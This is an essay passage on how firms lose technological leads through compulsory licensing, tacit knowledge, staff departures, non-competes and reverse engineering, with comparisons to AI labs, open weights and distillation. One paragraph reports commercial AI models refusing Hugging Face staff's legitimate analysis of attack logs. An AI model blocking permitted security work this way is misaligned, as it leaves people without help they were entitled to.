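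Late in 1972 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce American antitrust law, accused Xerox of monopolising the copier market. Xerox then had about 95 per cent of the revenue from plain-paper copiers in the United States. It settled in 1975. Under the terms described in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation* (Mamrak, 2023), Xerox had to license all its copier patents at home and abroad, including new ones issued up to 1981, and drop its infringement suits. Each licensee could choose three patents free of charge.

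Accounts differ on what a company paid after that, but the royalty could not exceed 1.5 per cent. *US Antitrust as an Anti-Competitiveness Weapon* (2025), an opinion piece from ITIF, a Washington think tank that considers the case a disaster, says Xerox also had to hand over written know-how, including detailed drawings of its machines. If so, competitors received some of the technical detail that patents usually leave out.

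Between 1972 and 1977, Xerox's share of newly installed plain-paper copiers, after subtracting machines that customers gave up, fell from nearly 100 per cent to less than 20 per cent. Prices fell by more than 30 per cent. More than a dozen companies entered the market, including Kodak from the United States and Canon, Konica and Ricoh from Japan.

A company's share of new machines changes much faster than its share of all machines in use. Suppose a company owns all 100,000 copiers in offices and supplies only 20 per cent of the next 50,000. It still has 110,000 out of 150,000, or 73 per cent. ITIF writes that Xerox's overall market share fell from about 95 per cent to under 14 per cent within four years of the decree, but it gives no source and may be comparing two different measures.

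### How much the Xerox decree explains

The decree cannot fully explain Xerox's falling share of new machines, because IBM and Litton entered before it and three of the five years of decline had passed by 1975. The FTC complaint may have encouraged competitors before any patent became available, as the 1949 suit against AT&T seems to have done.

Mamrak looks for the effect of the licences in about 2,200 narrow fields of technology, comparing those in which Xerox had to license a large share of the patents with related fields in which it had to license few or none. After 1975 other companies applied for about 160 more patents a year in total in the fields that the decree had opened. This increase is only 1.4 per cent of patenting in those fields, but many of those patents have nothing to do with copiers, so the effect on copier technology was probably much larger.

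Almost the entire increase came from established Japanese companies that already held copier patents. Japanese start-ups did not increase their patenting, and American companies did not measurably increase theirs, although the licences were open to them on the same terms. As the Yale survey would suggest, access to patents seems to have helped mainly companies that already knew enough to use them.

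The Japanese companies also built small, cheap copiers for offices that made few copies, a group that Xerox had barely served. In Mamrak's account, IBM and Kodak went after the large, fast machines from which Xerox made most of its sales. IBM could sell them through the same network it used for mainframes. Xerox was therefore losing business in both small and large copiers.

The decree probably made it quicker and safer to enter the copier market, especially for companies that could not afford years in court against Xerox. It doesn't explain why Xerox had left the small-office market to other companies. Mamrak counts patents rather than sales, so his study can't show how much of Xerox's lost market share was due to each cause.

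Licensing affected Xerox's own market but not AT&T's because patents had been the main barrier to competition in copiers. *How compulsory licensing shaped innovation in the Xerox case* (2026), a notice of Mamrak's published article from Charles River Associates, the consultancy where he now works, makes this comparison. AT&T could license its telephone patents for free and still keep competitors out by refusing to connect their telephones to its network. Xerox had no similar way to stop offices from using Canon copiers.

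Like AT&T, Xerox kept its laboratories, including PARC. Mamrak's comparison suggests that after 1975 Xerox filed 16 to 30 fewer patents a year than it would have without the antitrust order, a modest drop for a company that had lost most of its new business.

### Published methods and open weights in AI

AI developers have faced no orders like these, but they have given away a great deal by choice. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current large language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its mix of training text and the computing power used to train it. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out all three, citing competition and safety.

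Outsiders cannot easily separate the two reasons, because either one would lead a company to keep the same details secret. But the timing suggests that money mattered. OpenAI had little to lose by publishing while it had few customers. By 2023 it was selling access to its models, and a rival that learned its methods could sell the same thing. Its position was then closer to Xerox's than to AT&T's.

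Publishing a model's weights gives people the model, but not necessarily the knowledge to train the next one. It is a little like giving them transistors without instructions for making more. Some developers publish their methods along with the weights.

There are sound commercial reasons to give a model away, and the best known is called "commoditising your complement". A complement is something customers need alongside a company's own product, as a driver needs petrol as well as a car. If the complement becomes cheap, customers have more money left for the product. AT&T stood to gain from cheap transistors in much the same way.

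Meta gave a similar explanation in 2024 for releasing its Llama models. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing them did not undercut its revenue. He also did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed technology.

In *The moats are still shallow but the stakes are much higher*, an opinion piece for universities, Swift (2026) applies the idea to China. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and made its weights free to download. The next day Xi Jinping, China's president, called for open source and sharing in a speech in Shanghai. Swift thinks this could be statesmanship or an attempt to make American companies' main product worthless, and says either motive would lead to the same policy.

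The second motive differs slightly from AT&T's. A company that releases a model to hurt its rivals is giving away what they sell, and may want to sell it too. That makes sense for a follower with few paying customers to lose, but it becomes expensive once the follower has a large business of its own. This may give Chinese developers a reason to stop publishing weights as they catch up. Swift observes that people have repeatedly predicted they would stop, but they haven't.

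American companies have divided roughly according to what they sell. A week after Xi's speech, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others wrote to the government to warn against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, and Microsoft rents out computing power, so both can profit from a free model. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make most of their money selling access to their own models, did not sign. Google is an exception, because it also rents out computing power but did not sign.

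Customers also have reasons to want the weights. While investigating an attack on their systems in July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to use commercial models to analyse the attackers' logs. The models' safety rules blocked the requests, so the staff completed the analysis with a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines.

The same freedom worries governments. A joint British and American assessment found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, but that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work. Full access to the most capable models is becoming harder to get, even as other models become free. Anthropic, for example, has begun to offer its most capable model in two versions, a public one that blocks risky requests in biology and hacking and a less restricted one for partners it has checked.

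Open models have not yet taken much of the revenue. Swift cites figures from one large gateway, a service that passes customers' requests on to many models. Open models account for 29 per cent of usage there but less than 4 per cent of spending. Customers therefore pay roughly ten times as much per unit of use for closed models as for open ones, presumably because they save the closed models for harder work. The figures leave out companies that run open models on their own machines and those that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the shares of the whole market could be quite different.

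## Staff who take the knowledge with them

An engineer who changes employers can pass on knowledge that patents and published papers leave out, such as which approaches failed, how to adjust a process that has stopped working, and whom to ask for help. DuPont had to share its rayon business with a French company to get this kind of know-how, but a company can sometimes get it more cheaply by hiring someone who has it.

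### The laser that nobody could build from papers

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had managed more than about half that pressure. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) describes how the technique reached Britain. He interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that, in the summer of 1971, had built the laser or were trying to, and later at the North American laboratories that had helped them. Because the laser either worked or didn't, he could tell whether a laboratory had learned the technique.

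Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to build one. Collins mapped 12 main transfers of knowledge, four of which involved a person moving for a long period.

In an interview with Physics Today, he gave an example of what the papers left out. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the laser's big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode would then be too long, and its electrical properties would stop the laser from working. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

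Builders could also waste time on things that didn't matter. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A British laboratory found this impossibly difficult. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that co-operation between the British laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000.

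Some of this knowledge was missing from the papers because nobody realised it was important, and even the inventors did not fully understand why their lasers worked. But scientists also held things back. One of the Canadians told Collins that a published article always gave enough detail to prove you had done the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

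A company can tell its staff to keep a known secret, but it can't do much to protect a detail whose importance it hasn't noticed. It also can't easily teach that detail to new staff.

Seven laboratories are a small sample, and more detailed papers can convey some of the missing knowledge. A later article on the TEA laser included scale drawings and part numbers, though the American team that followed it still telephoned the authors first. Capable teams could also work things out for themselves, as one British and one French laboratory did when they built the more advanced version of the laser within six months of the Canadians.

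The delay can be much longer. Western laboratories did not repeat certain Russian measurements of sapphire until 1999, about 20 years after the originals. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of that delay to missing tacit knowledge. But the two sides also distrusted each other. A *Nature* editorial, *A little knowledge* (2014), called the importance of tacit knowledge "moot".

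### From Bell Labs to Intel

The semiconductor industry shows what can happen when people with this kind of knowledge keep leaving. William Shockley left Bell Labs in 1955 and started his own laboratory in California with money from the instrument maker Beckman. He brought detailed knowledge of a new Bell Labs method for making silicon transistors, which involved heating the silicon in a vapour of other elements. He couldn't persuade his old colleagues to join him, so he hired talented young scientists and engineers from elsewhere.

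When the famous physicist William Shockley left Bell Labs, the rest of its transistor team stayed. AT&T was already licensing its transistor patents, so Shockley could take little exclusive business with him.

In September 1957 eight of Shockley's recruits left together. They disliked his management, and they wanted to make transistors while he was increasingly interested in a four-layer switch. They founded Fairchild Semiconductor with funding from Fairchild Camera and Instrument, an East Coast company.

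Together, the eight could handle almost every stage of production. They included a metallurgist who could grow crystals, chemists and physicists who could treat the silicon, mechanical engineers who could build the equipment, and an electrical engineer who could test the results. They delivered their first transistors to IBM in the summer of 1958, less than a year after leaving. Shockley's laboratory never made a profit, and Beckman sold it in 1960.

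Fairchild soon made important inventions of its own. In 1959 Jean Hoerni, one of the eight, developed a way to protect a transistor's surface with an oxide layer. Robert Noyce, another of the eight, used it to design an integrated circuit that Fairchild could manufacture.

Hoerni and two other Fairchild founders left in 1961 to start another chip business. Charles Sporck, who knew how to make chips cheaply in large numbers, left in 1967 to run National Semiconductor and took several colleagues with him.

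Noyce and Gordon Moore left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel. Fairchild's researchers had recently developed the silicon gate, which made chips faster and let engineers fit more components on them, but the company was slow to put it into production. Intel used the same approach for its early memory chips. In 1970 it hired Federico Faggin, who had led the silicon-gate work at Fairchild, and he then led the design of Intel's first microprocessor.

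The transfer of the silicon gate is well documented because the same engineer worked on the technology at both companies. How much the departures contributed to Fairchild's decline is less clear, because its parent company's policies both hurt Fairchild directly and drove people away. The parent spent chip profits on other businesses and was slow to give staff a share of the company. By the time the oil-services company Schlumberger bought Fairchild in 1979, Fairchild had lost its technical lead and much of its market.

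Fairchild also hired from its rivals. It replaced Noyce with Lester Hogan of Motorola, who brought several colleagues. Motorola sued over trade secrets and lost in 1973.

The economist Steven Klepper found a similar pattern among early carmakers. He traced the backgrounds of the people who founded about 700 American companies and compared how long the companies survived. Roughly half of the new carmakers around Detroit were spin-offs, founded by people who had worked for another carmaker, compared with about 15 per cent elsewhere. Spin-offs from the most successful companies tended to last longest.

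This doesn't prove that the founders succeeded because of what they had learned, since successful companies attract able people, who might have done well anyway. Klepper also thought many spin-offs began with a disagreement about strategy, as Fairchild did. If so, the parent often lost an idea it had already decided not to pursue.

Departing staff probably spread only a small part of Bell Labs' knowledge, judging by citations of its transistor patents. Managers in the Yale survey rated other ways of learning from a rival above hiring its staff. Hiring seems to matter most when a process is new and difficult, and when a whole group moves together.

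### Does a ban on non-compete clauses matter?

In a non-compete clause, an employee promises not to join or start a competing business for some time after leaving. California's courts generally refuse to enforce these clauses because of a nineteenth-century statute, but Massachusetts did enforce them. In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that this difference helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers in California could change jobs freely and take their knowledge with them.

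Gilson compared two regions that differed in many other ways. The Boston companies specialised in minicomputers, which lost much of their market to personal computers. Workers around Boston also changed jobs often in the 1970s, and California's companies could still sue over trade secrets or use deferred pay to keep people.

Later data fit his argument only in part. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found in 2006 that computer workers changed employers more often in California than elsewhere. Workers in other Californian industries did not change employers more often than their counterparts elsewhere, although the same law covered them.

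Michigan offered a better test. It had banned non-competes in 1905, then accidentally repealed the ban in March 1985 as part of a wider antitrust reform. The legislative analysis ran to more than 20 pages without mentioning the change, and a local employment lawyer recalled that it came "out of the blue".

In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (2008), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had been active in Michigan, or in ten other states they classed as not enforcing non-competes, before the repeal. They counted a job change when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company.

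Job changes became more common in Michigan after the repeal, but they increased faster elsewhere. In the version published in 2009, the share of patents showing a new employer rose from 7.18 to 8.98 per cent in Michigan and from 7.95 to 10.80 per cent in the other states. If Michigan's rate had grown as fast as theirs, it would have reached about 9.75 per cent, and the actual rate was about 8 per cent lower than that.

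In the 2008 draft, the fall was 19.8 per cent for inventors outside the car industry, after adjusting for differences between inventors and companies. The effect was larger for inventors who specialised in a narrow field, who presumably had few potential employers other than competitors. They are also the people a laboratory might most fear losing.

Some of the comparison states, including Connecticut and Washington, enforced reasonable non-competes. This is a fairly small problem, because the comparison mainly depends on the states' rules staying the same. A more serious problem is that the repeal did not revive agreements signed while the ban was in force. Many of the inventors in the study would have been free to leave until they signed new agreements, so any immediate effect must have had another cause. The difference was also only about 100 to 200 job changes a year, and patent data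 leave out anyone who moves without patenting again.

It is even less clear that non-competes reduce the number of new companies. *Do Non-Compete Covenants Influence State Startup Activity?* (Carlino, 2021) compared Michigan with several groups of states between 1977 and 2013 and found that Michigan's repeal of its ban on non-competes had no effect on the rate at which new businesses appeared. In some comparisons, start-ups created more jobs after the repeal, perhaps because companies invest more when they expect to keep their staff.

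Non-competes can also push people out of a state. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, found that inventors, especially those with the most influential work, moved from Michigan to states that did not enforce the clauses. Another lawyer told Marx and colleagues that Michigan's employers liked non-competes as a "hiring shield" but came to miss their "hiring sword", the ability to recruit from rivals.

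The evidence suggests that enforcing non-competes modestly slows job changes. It doesn't show that banning them was enough to create Silicon Valley, or that enforcing them would have saved Fairchild.

### Departures from AI developers

Most of the leading American AI developers are based in California, so they generally can't use non-competes to keep their researchers. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues at the end of 2020 after disagreements about the company's direction and its approach to safety. They founded Anthropic in 2021. The founders included Tom Brown, the first author of OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan, who had led OpenAI's research on how models improve as developers add data and computing power.

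By December 2021 Anthropic was publishing experiments on a language model with 52 billion weights, a bit under a third as many as GPT-3. It released Claude in March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI kept its laboratory and a very large business but gained a serious competitor.

Anthropic's founders clearly brought experience of training large models, but we can only infer how much they relied on knowledge that OpenAI hadn't published. OpenAI had published papers on GPT-3 and Kaplan's results, which a good team elsewhere could have used. Anthropic's speed suggests that experience helped, as it did at Fairchild, but the founders were also unusually able and well funded.

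Other senior researchers have also left to start their own AI companies. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 and released a good small model within about five months. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, though two of her co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

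Competition for staff became very expensive in 2025. Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI laboratory. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

Such offers show how much Meta valued these people, but not why. It may have wanted to learn rivals' methods from them, to use their talent in future research, or simply to keep them from working for someone else.

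In August 2026, Google announced what Axios called a "sweeping rupture" in the leadership that had built its AI business (*AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026). A month earlier, researchers at a meeting in San Francisco had worried about talent collecting in a few closed labs, according to Heath's *The AI frontier is closing* (2026). If most people move between the same few companies, methods can spread quickly among those companies but slowly to everyone else.

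### Trade-secret suits

Companies that can't stop employees from leaving can still sue those who take secrets. On 28 August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, filed a *Complaint* (2025) accusing a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of fraud and of misappropriating trade secrets. In September xAI sued OpenAI, which Li had intended to join, accusing OpenAI of poaching staff to obtain confidential information, including source code.

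Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets case against OpenAI on 24 February 2026. She wrote that the complaint "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left xAI for OpenAI at around the same time (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code*, 2026).

xAI tried again, and Lin dismissed the new version on 15 June without allowing another. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI has appealed. In a brief reported in MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026), it argues that Lin wrongly discounted allegations from former xAI employees.

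The rulings are about what OpenAI did, so they don't settle whether useful knowledge moved. A researcher can obey the law and still know which experiments are worth repeating. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, discusses how even a company with proof that someone copied its files may struggle to show what happened next. A stolen training method might improve a model without leaving any recognisable trace in its weights.

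An earlier dispute over self-driving cars had stronger evidence. Google's sister company Waymo accused the engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 confidential files before he left to found a start-up that Uber later bought. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. The downloads were well documented, but Uber denied using Waymo's secrets.

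OpenAI now faces a similar suit from Apple, filed in July 2026 over consumer hardware rather than AI models. In August Apple alleged that at least 11 more of its former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI has since made the same kind of accusation against Apple, claiming that a former employee gave Apple confidential files about an unreleased AI product (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). The courts have not yet ruled on any of these allegations.

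### Does one departure matter less than in 1957?

Very large teams now build AI models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, while Google's 2023 paper on its Gemini models had more than 900. A company can also give each team access only to the parts of the work it needs. An engineer who leaves is then unlikely to know how to build the whole model.

But one person was often not enough in the 1950s either. Shockley knew as much about transistors as anyone, and his company failed. The eight who left him succeeded quickly, partly because they had the right mix of skills. Companies today can also hire several people from the same rival. A research director may know about the work in every compartment.

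A rival that already builds similar models may need to learn very little from someone it hires. Collins noticed that laboratories with more relevant expertise needed fewer visits to get their lasers working. Teaching a newcomer to train a leading model takes a whole team, but one person can tell an experienced rival in a sentence that a promising method failed, or that a crude one works as well as an expensive one.

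Compartments also make it harder for a company's own staff to learn from each other, and this can shorten the company's lead by more than the secrecy extends it. In the starting case of the simple model of catching up, the leader gains 10 points a year and stays six months ahead. Suppose compartments cut leakage by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6 a year. If the leader keeps gaining 10 points a year, its lead grows to eight months. If its progress slows to 8 points a year, the lead shrinks to five months.

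## Reverse engineering: how IBM lost control of the personal computer

Reverse engineering lets a company learn how a rival's product works by buying it and studying it, without hiring the rival's engineers. IBM's competitors reverse engineered its mainframes and its personal computer (PC). IBM kept most of the mainframe market, but it lost control of the PC's design within a few years of the launch in August 1981, and it later lost most of the sales.

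### Compatible mainframes

In the early 1960s, a customer that outgrew its IBM computer often had to rewrite its programs for a larger one. IBM solved this problem with System/360, which it launched on 7 April 1964 as a family of machines that ran the same software, according to IBM's own history. Customers could also combine processors, disk drives and other devices of different sizes, as long as they followed the System/360 standard.

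The standard helped IBM's competitors too. The Computer History Museum points out that the specifications were clear and easy to obtain, so other companies could make devices that plugged straight into an IBM machine. The Memorex 630 seems to have been the first such disk drive. IBM had about 74 per cent of the computer market in 1964 and preferred to lease its equipment, but customers could cancel a lease with 30 days' notice, according to ebbemunk.dk's *IBM fighting the Plug-Compatible Manufacturers*. IBM also set prices by what a device did rather than what it cost to make. ACS, the Australian computing society, explains that this let much smaller companies undercut it.

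Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of System/360, went further and copied the whole mainframe. He left IBM in 1970, after it ignored his advice about later models, and started a company that made compatible machines. IBM had planned to replace System/360 with a completely different design, but the system was so successful that later mainframes had to remain compatible with it. This gave Amdahl a way into the market, as the University of Auckland explains.

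IBM responded by cutting prices where it faced competition. In 1971 it also began offering lower rents on disk drives and similar devices to customers who signed one- or two-year leases, which made those customers harder for competitors to win over.

Amdahl's machines generally offered more computing for the money than IBM's, but they ran IBM's operating system, the program that manages a computer's basic work. IBM decided how that system would change, and its competitors had to keep up. IBM also had an excellent sales force and a reputation for reliability that competitors couldn't easily match with cheaper machines. It led the mainframe market through the 1980s, and ACS reports that none of the companies that copied its mainframes lasted beyond the 1990s.

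### A computer made from other companies' parts

IBM had little interest in personal computers while the buyers were mostly hobbyists. That changed in the late 1970s, when office workers began buying the Apple II to run the spreadsheet program VisiCalc. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) describes how IBM then entered the market.

A small group in Boca Raton, Florida, led by Bill Lowe, persuaded IBM's top management committee to let it build a PC in less than a year. Some observers thought IBM's usual process would have taken two or three years. Many IBM managers distrusted that process because it had recently produced the IBM 4300, a smaller computer full of compromises between divisions, and most customers had rejected it.

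The chief executive, Frank Cary, therefore protected the PC group from interference. Any manager who objected to its plans had to travel to headquarters, possibly as soon as the next day, and explain why to the committee. Nobody did so over the following year.

The group saved time by buying most of the parts. The processor, the chip that carries out a program's instructions, came from Intel. IBM first approached the owner of CP/M, then the leading operating system, but he worried that IBM would learn his secrets. IBM turned instead to Microsoft, a company with 32 employees, which bought a clone of CP/M to fill the order. Microsoft remained free to sell the system to other computer manufacturers.

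IBM designed one important part itself, the BIOS (basic input/output system), a small built-in program that links a computer's hardware to its software. For example, a program can use the BIOS to show a letter on the screen instead of controlling the display directly. A competitor could buy Intel's processor and Microsoft's operating system, but its machine would not reliably run IBM PC software without a BIOS that did the same things as IBM's.

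IBM published the PC's technical details, including the BIOS code, so that other companies could write software and make accessories for it. This worked very well. The official forecast was just over 200,000 sales, but IBM eventually sold several million of the first models. By 1984 the PC was bringing in more than $4 billion a year. As a separate company, the PC division would have been the third-largest computer maker in the world.

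But IBM controlled much less of the PC than it did of a mainframe.

| | IBM mainframe | IBM PC |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the processor | IBM | Intel |
| Owner of the operating system | IBM | Microsoft |
| Main sellers | IBM's sales force | IBM's sales force and shops such as Sears |
| What a maker of compatible machines had to create | A processor | A BIOS |

### How competitors copied the BIOS

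Anyone could read IBM's BIOS code in the manual, but IBM owned the copyright and was likely to sue a company that copied it. Writing a new BIOS was also risky, because a BIOS has to carry out precise tasks on particular hardware, and two good programmers may independently write some of the same lines. motd.co's *Phoenix Technologies Cloning the IBM PC BIOS* (2013) explains that the software company Phoenix Technologies knew it could never prove that its BIOS had nothing in common with IBM's. It needed to prove instead that any similar lines were a coincidence.

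Phoenix used the clean-room method. One team reads the original code and writes a specification of what the program must do, without using any of the code. One requirement might be that when a program sends the BIOS a letter, the BIOS displays it at the cursor and moves the cursor one space to the right. A lawyer usually checks the specification for copied material. A second team, which has never seen the original code, then writes a new program from the specification.

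Columbia Data Products had already used this method for a machine that the Computer History Museum considers the first IBM PC clone. It came out in June 1982, ten months after the original. Compaq announced a portable clone in November and began selling it in March 1983. Earlier rivals ran IBM PC software with varying success, but Compaq's machine could run nearly all of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *This week in 1982, Compaq announced the first true IBM PC clone*.

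Compaq's BIOS cost $1 million, according to This Day in Tech History's *Attack of the Clones*. That figure is hard to confirm, but even several million dollars would have been a small price to enter this market. Compaq sold more than $100 million worth of its portable computer in the first year, based on figures in the Computer History Museum's *Compaq Portable*.

Most of the copiers in Mansfield's study presumably had to work out much of the product for themselves, but Compaq could buy the main parts from IBM's suppliers. In Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*, Canion says that Apple and other manufacturers had protected their computers too well for Compaq to copy them. He thinks IBM didn't protect its PC as well because it was in a hurry and didn't expect much from the market.

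Phoenix then made cloning much easier for everyone else. During 1983 and early 1984, it developed a BIOS that any manufacturer could license, according to History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios*. A PC manufacturer with no skill in reverse engineering could now pay Phoenix for a compatible BIOS, whereas managers in the Yale survey thought only a handful of firms could copy a major innovation.

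### What the law allowed

Copyright protects a program's code but not its function, so anyone may write a new program that does the same thing. But in 1982, American courts had not yet settled how far copyright covered software stored on a chip.

*Apple v. Franklin* largely answered that question. Franklin Computer had put exact copies of Apple's operating system programs in an Apple-compatible machine, and in July 1982 a district court refused to order it to stop. On 30 August 1983 a federal appeals court reversed that decision and held that copyright protects machine-readable code as well as code that people can read. Companies could no longer expect to copy IBM's BIOS chip legally, but they could still write a compatible BIOS in a clean room. Compaq had been selling its portable for five months by then, so it had paid for a new BIOS before it could be sure it needed one.

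A clean room is no defence against a patent, which also covers inventions that someone else makes independently.

Most software is harder to study than IBM's BIOS because its owner keeps the readable code secret. Engineers have to copy the machine-readable version and convert it into code they can read. The games company Accolade did this with Sega's games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), an appeals court ruled that this was fair use, an exception to copyright, because Accolade needed the information for compatibility and had no other way to get it.

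In 2000 the same court reached a similar decision about Connectix, which had studied Sony's software to write a program that played PlayStation games on Apple computers. The program competed with Sony's console itself, much as Compaq's computers had competed with the IBM PC.

*The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* (Samuelson and Scotchmer, 2002) argues that reverse engineering does little to discourage invention in most industries. It usually takes competitors enough time and money that the inventor can still earn a good return. It also lowers prices and helps other companies improve on the product. Banning it would give a company permanent control of inventions it had never patented.

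Samuelson and Scotchmer add that a licence can save both sides the wasted effort. If copying a product would cost a competitor $1 million, it should be willing to pay up to that much for the same information, or more if the licence also saves time. The inventor then earns something from a competitor it could not have kept out. It can charge more if the product is harder to copy.

The argument fails when copying is so quick and cheap that an inventor can't recover its costs. Some American boat builders, for example, made a mould directly from a competitor's hull and used it to build identical boats. Samuelson and Scotchmer think a temporary ban on such moulding might make sense. The same worry now applies to distillation, in which a developer trains one AI model on the outputs of another.

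They also support a 1984 American law that lets companies copy the circuit layout of a competitor's computer chip to study it, but requires them to do their own design work before they sell a chip. A clean room has a similar effect, because the competitor still has to write its own program.

Samuelson and Scotchmer would allow reverse engineering of software to make compatible products, though they think the economics are more complicated than many lawyers had assumed. A company that publishes how to connect to its product can attract software and customers quickly, but it also makes the product easier to clone. Keeping these details secret gives the company more control, but its product may then attract too few programs to survive. Legal reverse engineering makes secrecy less rewarding, so it may discourage some companies from building a new system at all.

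It seems very unlikely that clones made the IBM PC a bad investment. IBM developed it in about a year, and its PC division was already highly profitable while clones were still fairly new.

### IBM tries to regain control

IBM lost its technical lead in PCs in 1986, when Compaq became the first to sell one with Intel's new 80386 processor. In April 1987 IBM replied with the PS/2, its most ambitious line of personal computers, according to The Digital Antiquarian, a website on computing history. The PS/2 had a new system, Micro Channel, for connecting add-on circuit boards. IBM owned the design, and customers' existing boards did not fit. To push customers towards the new machines, IBM stopped selling its most popular model, the PC/AT, in the United States.

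Micro Channel was most useful for connecting PCs to mainframes, which few customers wanted to do yet. In 1988 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard and several other manufacturers announced an alternative that also worked with older boards. Neither design lasted long, and within a few years Intel was promoting its own.

IBM also tried to regain some control of the operating system by developing a new one, OS/2, with Microsoft. The two companies fell out, and OS/2 then competed with Microsoft's Windows. By the early 1990s Windows had become the standard.

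At first, IBM made every PC of its design. By the early 1990s it was selling only 23 per cent of compatible PCs worldwide, according to figures that Samuelson and Scotchmer cite. The market had grown enormously, so IBM's much smaller share did not necessarily mean it sold fewer PCs than in the first years. IBM also kept its research laboratories, though it later cut their budget.

Much of the profit went to IBM's former suppliers. The clone makers had to compete with each other on price, but almost all needed an Intel-compatible processor and Microsoft's operating system. Microsoft's annual revenue grew from $24 million in 1982 to $4.1 billion in 1993, and its profit from $3.5 million to $794 million. Intel faced some competition from copies of its processors but still earned large returns from controlling their design.

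### The conflict inside IBM

Bresnahan and colleagues think it is unfair to blame IBM, as many people have, for buying the PC's processor and operating system from other companies. IBM had to act before another company's machine became the standard in offices, and it needed other companies to write software. A PC that IBM designed entirely by itself would probably have arrived too late.

They put more weight on conflict between the PC division and the rest of IBM. Both sold to many of the same companies under the IBM name, so they had to share a reputation even though they needed different ones. Mainframe customers wanted reliability and careful planning, while PC buyers wanted new machines quickly and at a good price. A company working that fast was bound to make some mistakes.

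IBM's mistakes were very public. The PCjr, a home computer from 1983, had an awkward keyboard and sold badly. The PC/AT had problems with its hard drives, which all came from one supplier. Managers elsewhere in IBM feared that customers would doubt the mainframes as well. IBM's salespeople were unhappy because they earned no commission when their customers bought a PC from a shop.

IBM gradually ended the PC division's independence. In 1983 its head, Don Estridge, lost his direct line to the chief executive. In January 1985 another division took over retail sales, and in June IBM moved 200 of the PC division's top executives from Florida to a site near headquarters in New York. New PCs now went through the same long consultations as other IBM products, and came out later than competitors' machines and at higher prices. This process also produced the PS/2, whose Micro Channel bus was much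 more popular with managers in the mainframe business than with PC buyers.

In this account, serious competition for mainframes came about a decade after IBM entered the PC market, and more from minicomputers and workstations than from PCs. IBM was therefore not simply holding back the PC to protect its mainframes.

The timing supports Bresnahan and colleagues, since IBM took away the division's independence before it fell behind Compaq. But Phoenix had begun licensing its BIOS only a year or so earlier. IBM was becoming slower just as cloning became easier, so this single case can't show how much each contributed. The evidence about IBM's decisions is also limited, because the top committee left few written records and the only first-hand account comes from Lowe, who took charge of the division again in 1985.

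IBM's slowness probably did so much damage in PCs because buyers could switch to clones. IBM had often been late with new technology in mainframes too, but mainframe customers had fewer alternatives, and even Amdahl depended on IBM's operating system. A PC buyer tired of waiting for IBM could get a compatible machine from Compaq and keep the same software.

Bresnahan and colleagues admit that it is hard to say how the PC division would have done if it had stayed independent. It would probably have sold more computers, but it might not have kept much more of the industry's profit. Compaq made decisions quickly and had no mainframe business to worry about, yet it never controlled the PC standard either. Like IBM, it bought its processors from Intel and its operating system from Microsoft.

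## Copying an AI model through its answers

Compaq could buy an IBM PC, open the case and read the BIOS code in the manual. A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic normally receives only the model's answers, not its weights. But a rival can train its own model on those answers, a method called distillation.

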